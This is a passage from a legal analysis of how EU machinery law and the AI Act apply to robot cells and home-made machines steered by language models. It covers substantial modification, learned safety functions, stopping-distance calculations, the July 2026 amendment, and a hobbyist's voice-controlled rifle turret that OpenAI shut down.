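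Getting the documents may be the hardest part. The AI Act requires the first provider to help its successor, but the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent rule, and van der Heijden and van Leeuwen point out that nobody can oblige the original manufacturer to give its technical file to a customer. The factory may have to buy the file, hire the integrator again or measure the cell's properties itself.

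Even if the modification is not substantial, the factory is still responsible as an employer. The directive on work equipment requires it to provide machines that are safe for its workers. The guideline recommends keeping a file with the risk assessment, the test results and the reasons why the change was not substantial. After an accident, an inspector would probably ask for that file first.

Under Article 17, an importer or distributor becomes the manufacturer if it modifies a product already on the market in a way that might affect compliance. A dealer that adds a language model to a robot cell before passing it on could therefore become the manufacturer, even where a factory making the same change would not meet the test in Article 3(16).

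### Guidance from the Commission's expert group

A factory looking for official help with these questions will find little. The Commission's expert group on machinery, which brings together national authorities and industry, has been preparing a guide to the regulation since January 2025, and an editorial group is drafting it. In its November 2025 progress report, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) expected first drafts by February 2026. Its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded two meetings on substantial modification and "slow progress". The experts held such a "wide variety of positions" on AI in safety functions that the subgroup's leader wrote a base text for them to comment on.

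The expert group endorsed the first four chapters of the guide on 5 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running summary by a firm that sells compliance software. The chapters cover protection of control systems against corruption, seat belts and other restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. None is about substantial modification. In October, the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The Commission planned to publish the complete guide before the end of 2026, but as of 11 November it had given no date.

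Even a finished guide would not settle the matter. The Commission confirmed at the expert group's April meeting that the guide is purely supportive and non-binding, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). When the group discussed seat belts, Member States warned that courts would follow the text of the regulation over any interpretation in the guide. Courts would presumably do the same in cases about robots.

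### When a learned system performs a safety function

A typical packing cell needs no notified body. Part A of Annex I lists the categories for which the manufacturer must always involve one. Two of the six entries concern machine learning:

- Point 5 covers safety components that use machine learning to perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".
- Point 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of this kind that nobody has placed on the market separately, and only in respect of those systems.

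A safety function carries out a protective measure against a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. Slowing the arm when a worker approaches is a safety function, but choosing which box a pump part goes into is not. In the constructed case, the laser scanner slows the arm, so the language model stays outside Part A even though it plans every movement.

The integrator could easily change that without noticing. Suppose it removes the scanner and adds a standing instruction for the model to stop the arm whenever a person appears in the camera images. The model now performs a safety function. If its behaviour also counts as self-evolving, the integrator needs a notified body. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act classed a vision system that stops a robot cell this way as a safety component under that act too, although the July 2026 amendment has since removed most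 of the consequences for machines.

The manufacturer can choose between three procedures. In the first, a notified body examines the design as a type, and the manufacturer then checks that each machine matches it. In the second, the notified body approves and supervises the manufacturer's whole quality system. In the third, it examines one individual machine, which probably suits a one-off cell best. For an embedded system, the notified body assesses only that system and leaves the fence and the gripper to the manufacturer. An integrator can also buy a learned safety component that a notified body has already assessed, and building it in does not by itself trigger another assessment.

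Conventional logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people are in Part B of the annex. Their makers do not need a notified body if they follow harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has recognised for this purpose) that cover all the relevant requirements. The learned systems in Part A need outside assessment whatever standards their makers follow.

### Whether a model with frozen weights is self-evolving

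The regulation never defines "self-evolving behaviour". Most neural networks change only during training, after which the developer freezes the weights. If the term covers only systems that keep learning in use, very few products need a notified body under points 5 and 6, but if it covers any behaviour that a machine has learned, nearly every AI safety function needs one.

TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) takes the narrow reading and concludes that the regulation's AI rules do not cover fully trained systems, which are especially important in practice. TÜV AI.Lab is a joint venture of German testing companies. Its paper argued against taking machines out of the AI Act, and a large gap in the machinery rules helped that argument. Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues the opposite: the regulation classifies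 systems by what they are capable of, so a network that adapted during training has self-evolving behaviour even if nobody lets it learn afterwards. Intertek sells assessments of such systems, and it refers to research and expert interpretations without naming any.

The regulation's wording mostly supports TÜV AI.Lab's reading. A network that engineers train and then freeze has not evolved by itself in the ordinary sense. Under the general principles of Annex III, manufacturers must consider hazards that may arise during the machine's lifecycle from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests change after the sale. The rules on control systems also mention a learning phase, during which dangerous changes to the machine's settings are prohibited.

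Intertek's reading better fits the purpose of outside assessment. Recital 54 justifies such assessment by the systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen network that fails to recognise a person in a dark coat is as opaque as one that is still learning. Recital 55 excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network arguably meets the first half of that description but not the second, since nobody programmed its responses one by one, so the recital doesn't settle whether it is excluded.

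A language-model agent can save notes about failed grasps and read them before its next attempt, so its behaviour changes while its weights stay the same. That looks like partially self-evolving behaviour, even on a fairly narrow reading of the term. A rented model can also change overnight when its supplier installs a new version. The factory then sees different behaviour, but the system has not evolved by itself, because the supplier changed it.

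In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), manufacturers' associations asked that points 5 and 6 not apply until at least 24 months after the guide had settled the interpretation. They wrote that disagreement about which products are covered can significantly affect the choice of a machine's architecture. IBF Solutions lists signatories representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and material-handling equipment. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an account of the July amendment by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, still gives 20 January 2027 as the regulation's starting date and mentions no delay for points 5 and 6.

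For now, an integrator that gives a learned system a safety function would be prudent to plan for assessment by a notified body. It can avoid the question of outside assessment by giving the learned system no safety functions. But some requirements in Annex III refer to self-evolving machines whether or not the learned part has a safety function, so the dispute still matters for the planning model.

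### Requirements for the control system

Annex III contains the safety requirements themselves. Several of them bear directly on a cell that takes its movements from a remote model:

- Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. The same goes for foreseeable human errors and for foreseeable attacks by outsiders.
- The loss of a network connection must not make the arm start unexpectedly, drop what it is holding or become impossible to stop.
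- A remote device that communicates with the machine must not cause a hazardous situation. The machine must also record changes to its software and configuration.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may alter the settings of safety functions where this could be dangerous.

The first of these is the hardest for a language model, because nobody can guarantee that the model will never return a wrong position. The regulation requires that wrong positions do no harm, not that they never occur, so the integrator has to protect people by means that still work when the model is wrong.

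If the cell counts as self-evolving and can operate with varying autonomy, further requirements apply. The cell must keep to its defined task and movement space and allow someone to correct it at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also tell its operators, in terms they can understand, what it will do and why. A language model can easily produce a sentence such as "moving the housing to box three", but the sentence is useful only if the arm then does that.

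### How far a person walks before the arm stops

Suppose a worker walks through the open side of the fence towards the moving arm. The scanner must detect the worker early enough for the arm to stop before they meet. ISO 13855, an international standard whose current edition dates from 2024, gives the method for calculating the distance:

S = (K × T) + D + Z

S is the minimum distance between the detection boundary and the danger. K is the person's approach speed, for which the standard uses 1.6 metres per second when walking. T is the time from detection until the dangerous movement has ended. D (written in the standard with the subscript DS) allows for how far a person can reach past the boundary before the device detects them. Z covers further allowances, such as measuring errors.

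With a laser scanner and a safety controller, assume that T is 0.3 seconds, including the arm's braking time. The worker covers 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 metres. If the language model has to detect the worker instead, the program takes a picture and sends it to a data centre, the model generates an answer, the answer comes back and the arm brakes. If this takes 2.5 seconds, the worker covers 1.6 × 2.5 = 4 metres. Assuming a combined allowance of 1.2 metres for D and Z, the boundary must be 1.68 metres from the danger in the first case and 5.2 metres in the second, which takes up more floor than most factories would give to one packing station.

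A faster model would shorten the distance, but T has to be a time that the system never exceeds in normal operation, not an average. A reply over the internet usually takes a second or two but occasionally takes ten, and a person walks 16 metres in ten seconds. The calculation also assumes that the device detects the person every time. ISO 13855 does not consider people who run, jump or fall towards the machine, so the integrator must address those cases separately in its risk assessment.

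### The separate safety controller

Integrators therefore usually use separate equipment for the safety function. The scanner, the emergency stop and any door switches send signals to a safety controller, a small computer with duplicated circuits that check each other. When the scanner detects a person, the controller signals the arm to stop or cuts power to its motors. The model's commands reach the arm through ordinary software, which cannot override the stop. Many arms also have built-in safety functions that limit their speed and the space they can enter, and the integrator sets these limits where the model cannot change them.

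Another reason for the separation is that safety functions must be shown to be reliable. Engineers grade these functions by performance level, and for robots they commonly aim for level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing such a rate with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about three million hours, or roughly 340 years, of operation without a dangerous failure. Engineers can avoid this for a conventional controller by calculating the rate from component data and reviewing the software line by line, but neither method works for a large neural network. The comparison is rough because the figure mainly concerns random hardware faults, but it shows why a good test record over a few months would not be enough.

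The main standard for this work is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 is for robot makers and Part 2 is for integrators. Under Part 2, the integrator assesses the risks of the complete application, including the gripper, the workpieces and the tasks people do nearby. The integrator decides which safety functions the robot cell needs and how reliable each must be, lays out the cell accordingly, and then verifies and validates the finished installation. It must also consider cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety, and give the user instructions that cover the remaining risks.

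The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" and refers to collaborative applications. The same arm may be safe beside a worker when it hands over a sponge and unsafe when it hands over a blade, so the arm alone can't be called safe for working with people. This is a problem for an integrator that uses a general-purpose model, because the standard requires the integrator to know the task and the workpiece, while the customer is paying for a machine that can take on new ones.

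Following the standard is voluntary. If the Commission recognises it under the Machinery Regulation, a cell that complies with it is presumed to meet the Regulation's requirements, but only those the standard covers. In spring 2026 the Commission was reviewing about 670 existing standards and planned to add restrictions where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. An integrator may therefore have to show by other means that its cell meets those requirements.

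Separation also makes later changes easier. The sorter in the Dutch guideline has netting that catches parcels when the software sends them the wrong way, so a software error puts nobody in immediate danger. The sorter's owner can therefore reconfigure the software without treating the change as safety-related. If the pump factory's fence and scanner protect people whatever the arm does, the factory can make a similar argument when it replaces one model with another.

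### Dangers that the safety controller does not detect

The argument has limits because the safety controller reacts to people and positions but has no information about what the arm is doing or why. If the model moves the gripper too fast with a loose grip, a 5 kg pump part can fly over the fence while every safety function works as designed. Annex III also forbids this, because no piece the machine holds may fall or be ejected. The integrator would have to limit the acceleration, choose a gripper that holds on when power fails, or build a higher fence.

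Some robot cells have no fence, and the arm may touch people as long as the force stays below limits that depend on the part of the body. Integrators check these limits for particular grippers and workpieces. If the model directs the arm to pick up a forgotten screwdriver, the same force acts on a much smaller area of skin, but the controller still measures a permitted force and lets the arm continue.

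The model's choice of object can also make the calculated distance too short. The integrator measured the stopping time of 0.3 seconds with parts of up to 5 kg. If the model directs the arm to pick up something heavier and the arm needs 0.5 seconds to stop, a worker covers 0.8 metres in that time, 32 centimetres more than the integrator allowed for. This happens even though the safety controller sends its stop signal on time. A weight limit would prevent this only if equipment other than the model enforced it.

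Other harm comes later. The model might put a cracked housing into a box of good ones, and the pump might then fail in a customer's cellar. It might also drop a lithium battery into a crusher. No scanner can prevent such harm, because nobody is near the arm when the mistake happens.

In each of these cases, the first question is whether the integrator's risk assessment covered the object and the movement. The integrator can defend its assessment well if the manual allows only pump parts up to 5 kg and a sensor in the wrist blocks heavier loads. If the sales brochure promised that the cell could pack anything, the integrator should have assessed objects such as the screwdriver.

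## The July 2026 amendment that moved machines out of most of the AI Act

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, would have added a second set of duties to those in machinery law for machines with high-risk AI. The Digital Omnibus on AI removed almost all of these extra duties for machines from 27 July 2026. The removed provisions include Article 25, which can turn a customer into the provider and requires a model supplier to help whoever builds its model into a high-risk system.

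### From Section A to Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU product laws that can make an AI system high-risk. For products under the laws in Section A, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly. For products under the laws in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, the EU is supposed to write corresponding requirements into the sector's own rules, and few articles of the AI Act apply. The Omnibus deleted machinery from Section A and added the Machinery Regulation to Section B.

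Under the new Article 2(2), only these provisions apply to a high-risk AI system in a machine:

- Article 6(1), which determines whether the system is high-risk;
- Article 60a, a new article that lets Member States allow tests in real-world conditions;
- Articles 102 to 110, which amend other EU laws, mostly on transport;
- Article 111, on systems that are already on the market, and Article 112, on reviews of the Act;
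- Articles 57 to 59, on regulatory sandboxes (test schemes that an authority supervises), but only once machinery law contains the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

None of these contains a safety requirement for a robot. Article 60a comes closest to being useful to a robot maker, but a Member State must first adopt a framework for such tests and notify the Commission. The maker must then agree on a test plan with the authority.

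The restriction covers only AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). General-purpose models are still subject to their own rules, because a model is not a system. If a warehouse robot's software also scores the staff's performance, that function is high-risk because it is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and the full duties apply to it. If the AI in a machine isn't high-risk, the Act's general rules still apply to it, such as the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Read literally, Article 2(2) exempts the high-risk systems it covers from that duty, even though less dangerous systems must comply. The 2024 text had the same oddity for cars and aircraft.

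### Purpose and failure

A manufacturer therefore still has to know whether its AI is a safety component. Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The Omnibus added that a component fulfils a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. According to recital 7, the provider determines this purpose.

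The second alternative, dangerous failure, depends much less on what the provider declares. According to a table in the European Commission's draft guidelines, the evidence for a safety function is the provider's own documents, which gives the provider a high degree of control over the outcome. The evidence for dangerous failure is the system's architecture and the ways it can fail.

Two new paragraphs in Article 6 exclude very little from the definition of a safety component. Under paragraph 1a, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component. But under paragraph 1b, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component anyway, even if it only automates a task such as packing boxes. The AI that remains excluded neither protects nor endangers anyone,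 and it was hardly a safety component before. The change may matter for property damage, because paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. A system that could damage pump housings but not injure anyone may now be outside the definition.

The draft guidelines illustrate the first alternative with a camera system that detects people in a robot cell and stops or slows the arm to prevent injury. An example of the second is AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if, given the appliance's design, a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, explosion or fire. AI that only adjusts the heating schedule to a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result is a cold house or a high bill. Another example of the second alternative is AI that times a lift's doors and detects obstacles, which is meant to make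 the lift efficient but could injure someone if it malfunctions.

A model that plans an arm's movements resembles the gas and lift systems more than the camera. It controls something that can hurt people, though its purpose isn't to protect anyone. The Commission's draft counts wrong outputs, late outputs and misclassifications as failures, so a wrong target position is a failure even if the code has no bug. But the danger must be more than theoretical, and it must arise in the context of the product.

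The fence and the scanner therefore seem to affect whether the model is a safety component. If they work independently of the model and cover everything the arm can do, including throwing a part, a wrong position only spoils a box and the model is arguably not a safety component. In an open kitchen, the same model with the same documentation would be one. The draft doesn't expressly say that separate safeguards count, and an inspector could object that a risk assessment starts with the hazards before anyone adds guards. But the gas example makes the answer depend on the appliance's design, which suggests that the equipment around the AI counts too.

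The word "failure" also doesn't fit some accidents well. A robot arm that hands a child a knife because someone told it to has worked as designed. That doesn't exclude the model from the definition if its failures would also be dangerous, but the definition clearly wasn't written for machines that cause harm by following instructions.

### Which machines need outside assessment

A dangerous failure makes the AI high-risk only if the product must also undergo third-party conformity assessment. Under the Commission's draft, the machines that meet this condition are those in the categories listed in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. These include the Part B categories, even though manufacturers of those machines can avoid using a notified body by following harmonised standards. In the Commission's view, the choice of procedure does not change how risky the product is. The Omnibus confirms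 that high-risk status does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body.

Ordinary robot arms are in neither part of that annex. The table applies both conditions to the draft's examples and to some planning models.

| AI system | Safety component? | Outside assessment? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion optimiser in a gas appliance | Yes, if a fault could cause fire or poisoning | Yes | Yes |
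| Door control in a lift | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Camera that stops a robot arm when it detects a person | Yes, by purpose | Yes, if it is self-evolving or sold separately as a device for detecting people | Yes, in those cases |
| Model planning an arm behind independent safeguards | Doubtful | No | No |
| Model planning an arm in an open kitchen | Yes, by failure | No | No |
| Model controlling a garage's vehicle lift | Yes, by failure | Yes | Yes |

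The kitchen arm could hurt someone with a single wrong movement, but it does not count as high-risk because robot arms are not on the list. Vehicle lifts are on it, for reasons unrelated to AI. The July amendment therefore removed duties that would never have applied to most arms controlled by a language model.

The new Article 6(1c) largely prevents a robot with Wi-Fi from coming back into Section A through the law on radio equipment, which is still listed there. Under this article, a product that needs outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, does not meet the second condition.

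### Roles without Article 25

The amendment does matter for learned safety functions and for machines such as the vehicle lift. For these, the Commission must adopt delegated acts, rules that it makes itself under powers from Parliament and the Council. They must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, reflecting these parts of the AI Act:

- Chapter III, Section 2, which covers risk management, training data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity;
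- Article 17, on quality management;
- Article 19, on keeping logs;
- Article 72, on monitoring products after sale;
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents.

This list omits Articles 25 and 26. Article 26 requires employers using high-risk AI to inform the affected workers and to assign competent people to oversee it.

Machinery law's rules on manufacturers and substantial modification overlap with much of Article 25 of the AI Act. If a factory removes the scanner from its packing cell and relies on the model to stop for people, it creates a new hazard that calls for new protective devices. The factory will then normally become the manufacturer under machinery law, whether or not the AI Act applies.

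But under machinery law, unlike under Article 25, a new purpose alone does not shift any duties. Duties shift only if someone changes the machine itself, physically or digitally, in a way the manufacturer did not foresee. When a language model controls a machine, one typed sentence can change what the machine does. A court might treat a new standing instruction as a digital change and a single order as use, even if the wording is the same. If the manufacturer designed the machine to take typed instructions, it will also be hard to argue that the manufacturer did not foresee them.

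The other gap concerns help from the model supplier. Suppose a company supplies the same model to a maker of passenger lifts and a maker of vehicle lifts, and both products count as high-risk. The supplier must sign a written agreement with the passenger-lift maker on the help it will provide. It does not have to sign one with the vehicle-lift maker, because vehicle lifts are machinery. The vehicle-lift maker has only what it can negotiate and what the separate rules for general-purpose models entitle it to. Where these duties still apply, the Omnibus strengthened them by making breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable with fines.

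The Commission could probably use the delegated acts to require manufacturers to obtain adequate information from their suppliers, but probably not to oblige suppliers to give it. Its mandate is to add "health and safety requirements" for AI systems to Annex III, and a supplier's duty to cooperate does not seem to be a requirement for a machine. Delegated acts can also change only non-essential parts of a law, and deciding who owes duties to whom looks essential. A duty on manufacturers is more likely to fit the mandate, because the Commission must also add quality management and incident reporting to the annex, and neither is a property of a machine.

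### What applies until August 2028

The Machinery Directive of 2006 governs new machines until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. From then on, the Regulation's Annex III applies in its present form, including its rules on control systems and self-evolving behaviour. The European Commission said at the April 2026 meeting of its machinery expert group that existing type-examination certificates remain valid until they expire, but that the product must also meet any new requirements that apply to it. If a machine needs a fresh examination for these requirements, a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate covering AI, cybersecurity or both.

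The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028 for lifts, and would have begun then for machines if the Omnibus had left them in Section A. Until that date, the duties apply to neither. If the Commission is late with the delegated act, lift makers' duties will still begin on that date, but machine makers will have no corresponding duties until the act applies.

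Meanwhile, the Omnibus lets manufacturers use the AI Act's harmonised standards. If high-risk AI in a machine complies with them, it is presumed to meet the requirements of Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems". The Commission has yet to write those requirements, so for now the presumption has little to apply to. There are also hardly any standards to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

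The amendment may leave machine makers worse off than before in one respect. If a lift maker lawfully sells one unit of an AI door system before August 2028, Article 111 lets it keep selling that type without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This exemption does not extend to machinery law, under which every new unit must meet the rules in force when it goes on sale. Unless the delegated act contains a transition period, a robot maker may have to redesign its product when a lift maker in the same position would not.

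### Industry, Berlin and the trade unions

The digital-industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the deal in *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement published on 7 May, the morning after negotiators reached it. It said manufacturers would no longer face double conformity assessment, saving a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year. It complained that the deal left out medical devices.

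Because the two laws overlap, a manufacturer of a learned safety function would have had to apply two definitions of a safety component and two of a substantial modification. It would also have had to keep records for at least six months under one law and a year under the other. But "double assessment" overstates the problem, since for Section A products the AI requirements form part of the assessment that the product law already requires. The saving would come mainly from dropping a second set of requirements and documents, and a firm that builds ordinary packing cells would save little.

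Machinery entered the amendment late. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains Member States' February 2026 comments on a draft whose title named only the AI Act and the aviation regulation as laws to be amended. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus Fails*, a brief news item, reports that talks on 28 April broke down over how the AI Act should treat machinery and toys. The commentary site HumanXAI (2026), citing Politico, attributes the eventual exemption to Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who it says wanted to keep Siemens and Bosch competitive. That account is second-hand, but it fits German industry's interest in the change.

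The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the move. *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, written by ETUC representatives in Social Europe, describes a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. The AI fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. Nobody can later establish whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The representatives argue that the AI Act already had ways of avoiding duplication, and that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

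The point about standards is right, especially while Annex III lacks the requirements they are meant to support. The claim that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations goes too far, since Annex III already requires records of safety-related decisions for some self-evolving machines. The unions also fear that a narrower definition of safety component could exclude the forklift's brakes. The present definition includes them because their purpose is to prevent injury. The second condition is a bigger obstacle to classifying the forklift's braking model as high-risk. Forklifts are not a listed category as such, so the model may never qualify if it is built in and its weights are frozen.

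The unions had more success on a related issue. The ETUC opposed the industry associations' request to postpone outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems. According to IBF Solutions, the ETUC argued that companies that had done nothing since the rules were announced would not use extra time either. In March 2026 the expert group published a revised industry paper that dropped the request without explanation.

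Safety specialists have been less united in criticising the move. TÜV AI.Lab argued against it, while EUROGIP describes it as a reorganisation of duties whose practical effect will depend on the delegated acts.

Legislators used a milder option for the products that stayed in Section A. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by August 2027 where a product law already gives equivalent protection, so that particular AI Act duties can be limited. The duties apply to these products unless the Commission removes them, but do not apply to machines until the Commission adds them. Using the milder option for machines too would have addressed the duplication without making protection depend on the Commission meeting a deadline.

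### Progress on the delegated acts

The Commission does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026. The ETUC's representatives want a timetable with milestones, a role for unions and safety experts, and an explanation of how each safeguard will be carried over. Manufacturers have reason to want the same, because they are designing machines to sell in 2028 without knowing the requirements.

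After the Commission adopts an act, Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this by another two. To allow for the full four months, the Commission would have to notify them by early April 2028. Even then, manufacturers could have only days between the end of the objection period and the date the rules apply. According to an explanatory memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, the new rules will also apply directly in Northern Ireland.

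The Commission has also hired a contractor to analyse accident data for high-risk machinery. At the April meeting, participants asked whether this study might lead to changes in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission replied that any amendment would go through the usual consultation. If an amendment added robot arms to that annex, the model controlling the kitchen arm would meet the second condition and become high-risk, even though neither the model nor its declared purpose had changed.

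## A hobbyist's voice-controlled rifle turret

Factories and machine makers usually know that product law applies to them, but a private person who uses a language model to control a home-made machine may not. EU law also treats such people inconsistently. The best-known example of such a machine is a rifle turret.

### What the videos showed

In August 2024 an engineer who posts as STS 3D began publishing videos of a motorised swivel chair. By November the chair had become the base of a gun mount, according to Kowatek's *Viral ChatGPT-powered sentry gun gets shut down by OpenAI*, a blog's copy of an Ars Technica report. A new video that spread widely in early January 2025 showed the mount linked to OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets developers add spoken conversation with the company's models to their own programs. The engineer told ChatGPT "we're under attack from the front left and front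 right" and asked it to respond accordingly. The rifle swung round and fired towards the nearby walls, and a cheerful voice then offered further help.

The videos show the mount firing only blanks and simulated lasers. Tangermann wrote in the Futurism article *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull* that it was unclear how the engineer had connected the model. The report that Kowatek copied compares ChatGPT's part to an overwrought voice-activated remote control. That seems fair for the aiming, since the engineer spoke the directions aloud. But the order did not mention shooting, so either the model or the engineer's own program must have added that step, and the videos don't show which.

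OpenAI told Futurism that it had "proactively identified this violation of our policies" and had ordered the developer to stop before the site asked about it. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* that, according to the company's spokesperson, its policies prohibit using its models to build or operate weapons or to automate "certain systems that can affect personal safety". The company revoked the developer's API access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system*.

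### What OpenAI's policy covers now

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, still ban "weapons development, procurement, or use" and explicitly name conventional weapons. National security and law enforcement customers need the company's approval. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners for particular uses, but a private person with a rifle mount would have no realistic chance of getting one.

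The policy has no rule specifically about controlling hardware. It no longer includes the phrase about systems that can affect personal safety. The closest current rule bans automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", which covers actions that materially affect someone's safety. The examples of sensitive areas include medicine, critical infrastructure and product safety components. An integrator that removed the laser scanner from a packing cell and relied on an OpenAI model to stop the arm when people come near would probably break this rule, because nobody can review a stop signal in a fraction of a second. It is much less clear whether the rule covers a model that only plans the arm's movements. The list of areas is open-ended, but packing boxes isn't much like any of the examples.

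### A weapon under EU law

Nothing in the reports suggests that the engineer built the turret in the EU, so this is hypothetical. Article 2(2)(d) of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) excludes "weapons, including firearms", so the builder of a rifle turret would need no risk assessment, technical file or CE mark under that law. According to a recital, the legislators excluded weapons to avoid regulating the same product twice, because Directive (EU) 2021/555 already covers them.

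The two laws address different dangers, though. The directive concerns who may acquire and possess weapons. It sets minimum conditions, and each Member State issues the licences and may be stricter. National authorities could therefore check whether the builder may own the rifle, and national law may also restrict where anyone can fire it. Machinery law would have required the builder to address the risk that someone walks in front of the mount while it is turning, or that the control system misinterprets a spoken order. Once the exclusion applies, those risks fall under national firearms and criminal law, which vary by country.

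It isn't certain that the exclusion covers the whole turret. The article refers to weapons in general, but the recital refers only to those subject to the directive, which might include the rifle but not the motorised mount. On that reading, the builder would have to certify the safety of a machine built to fire a gun. A court would more likely treat the rifle and mount as one weapon. In that case, any machinery duties that applied to the swivel chair of August 2024, which was plainly not a weapon, would have ended when the builder added the rifle.

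Declaring a peaceful purpose would not help the builder much. The European Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive of 2006 says that tools that drive in nails with an explosive cartridge count as machinery because EU weapons law exempts devices designed for industrial or technical purposes, but only if they "can be used for the stated purpose only". Medical-device law was less strict with BioSemi's brain-wave recorder, which stayed outside that law because of the purpose its maker declared, even though a buyer could have converted it for diagnosis.

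The AI Act has no general exclusion for weapons. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, it exempts AI systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever develops them. A private person acting out an attack for a video probably has no such purpose, so the Act would apply to the turret's AI. But that AI would not be high-risk, because weapons are not on the Act's list of sensitive uses and Annex I lists neither weapons nor the laws governing them. It would therefore carry far fewer duties than a program that ranks job applicants.

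### The same machine with a paint sprayer

If the turret held a paint sprayer instead of a rifle, the owner could say "a bit more on the left", the model would turn this into a direction, and the machine would paint the garage wall. It would be machinery, because its motor-driven parts are joined together for a specific application, and none of the exclusions obviously covers it.

Under Article 3(18)(b), anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use is a manufacturer, with no exception for private people. The directive has a similar rule, and the Commission's guide explains that a manufacturer under the directive can be an individual and that a person who builds for their own use must fulfil all the obligations. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, also included the rule, covering a person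 who builds machines for "his or her own use".

Read literally, the rule requires a hobbyist to go through the same steps as a robot company, from the technical file to the CE mark. The hobbyist must also put their name, postal address and the year of construction on the machine. They must write instructions, even though they would be the only reader, and provide the essential safety information on paper because the user is not a professional. They do not need a notified body, because a paint sprayer is not in a listed category.

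These duties begin when the machine is first used for its intended purpose. The guide allows brief testing beforehand, under the manufacturer's full control, as long as it isn't a cover for real use. Spraying a few old boards would be testing, but painting the garage would put the machine into service. Hobbyists seldom write down a purpose, so an inspector would have to infer it from what the machine does or from any videos its builder has posted.

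### Building and modifying

Suppose a neighbour buys a finished painting robot with a CE mark and connects it to a language model. The robot can now turn towards people it could not reach before, and it needs a new sensor wired into its safety controls. A painting firm that did this would have made a substantial modification and become the manufacturer. The neighbour does not become the manufacturer, because Article 18 exempts non-professionals who modify their own machines for their own use.

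Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide by two compliance consultants, calls this exemption strange. It is at least as strange that the person who built a similar machine from parts has no exemption. Both machines could spray a passer-by in the face, but the law requires a technical file only for the one built from parts.

One possible justification is that the bought robot has already passed a conformity assessment, so most of it is known to be safe. This reasoning holds for small changes, but a substantial modification by definition brings a risk the manufacturer did not plan for.

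A better justification is that the builder knows the design, which is the Regulation's reason for leaving the assessment to manufacturers. Someone who builds a sprayer from parts chose the motors and knows how they fit together, whereas the neighbour has no right to the original technical file. But a factory that modifies a machine has no right to the file either, and it still becomes the manufacturer. The hobbyist's knowledge also doesn't extend to the model, which is as opaque to them as it is to an integrator.

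The history of the rule probably explains more. The guide's discussion of own use is mostly about companies that assemble machinery on their own sites, where employees work beside it and may have no say in how it was built. It makes sense to treat such a company as a manufacturer, and the wording happens to cover hobbyists too. An exemption for private builders like the one for private modifiers would remove the inconsistency without affecting those employees. This law would then no longer protect visitors and neighbours from home-made machines, but it does little to protect them in practice now, because market inspectors rarely have a reason to visit private garages. Article 5 lets Member States set their own rules to protect people while someone installs or uses a machine, and those rules could cover visitors and neighbours.

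Whether a hobbyist is building a machine or modifying one can also be hard to predict. A bare robot arm is often only partly completed machinery, so a hobbyist who adds a sprayer and a language model completes the machine and becomes its manufacturer. If the seller had supplied the same arm with a sprayer and a simple painting program, the hobbyist could replace that program with the model without taking on any obligations.

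### Can a private builder be a provider?

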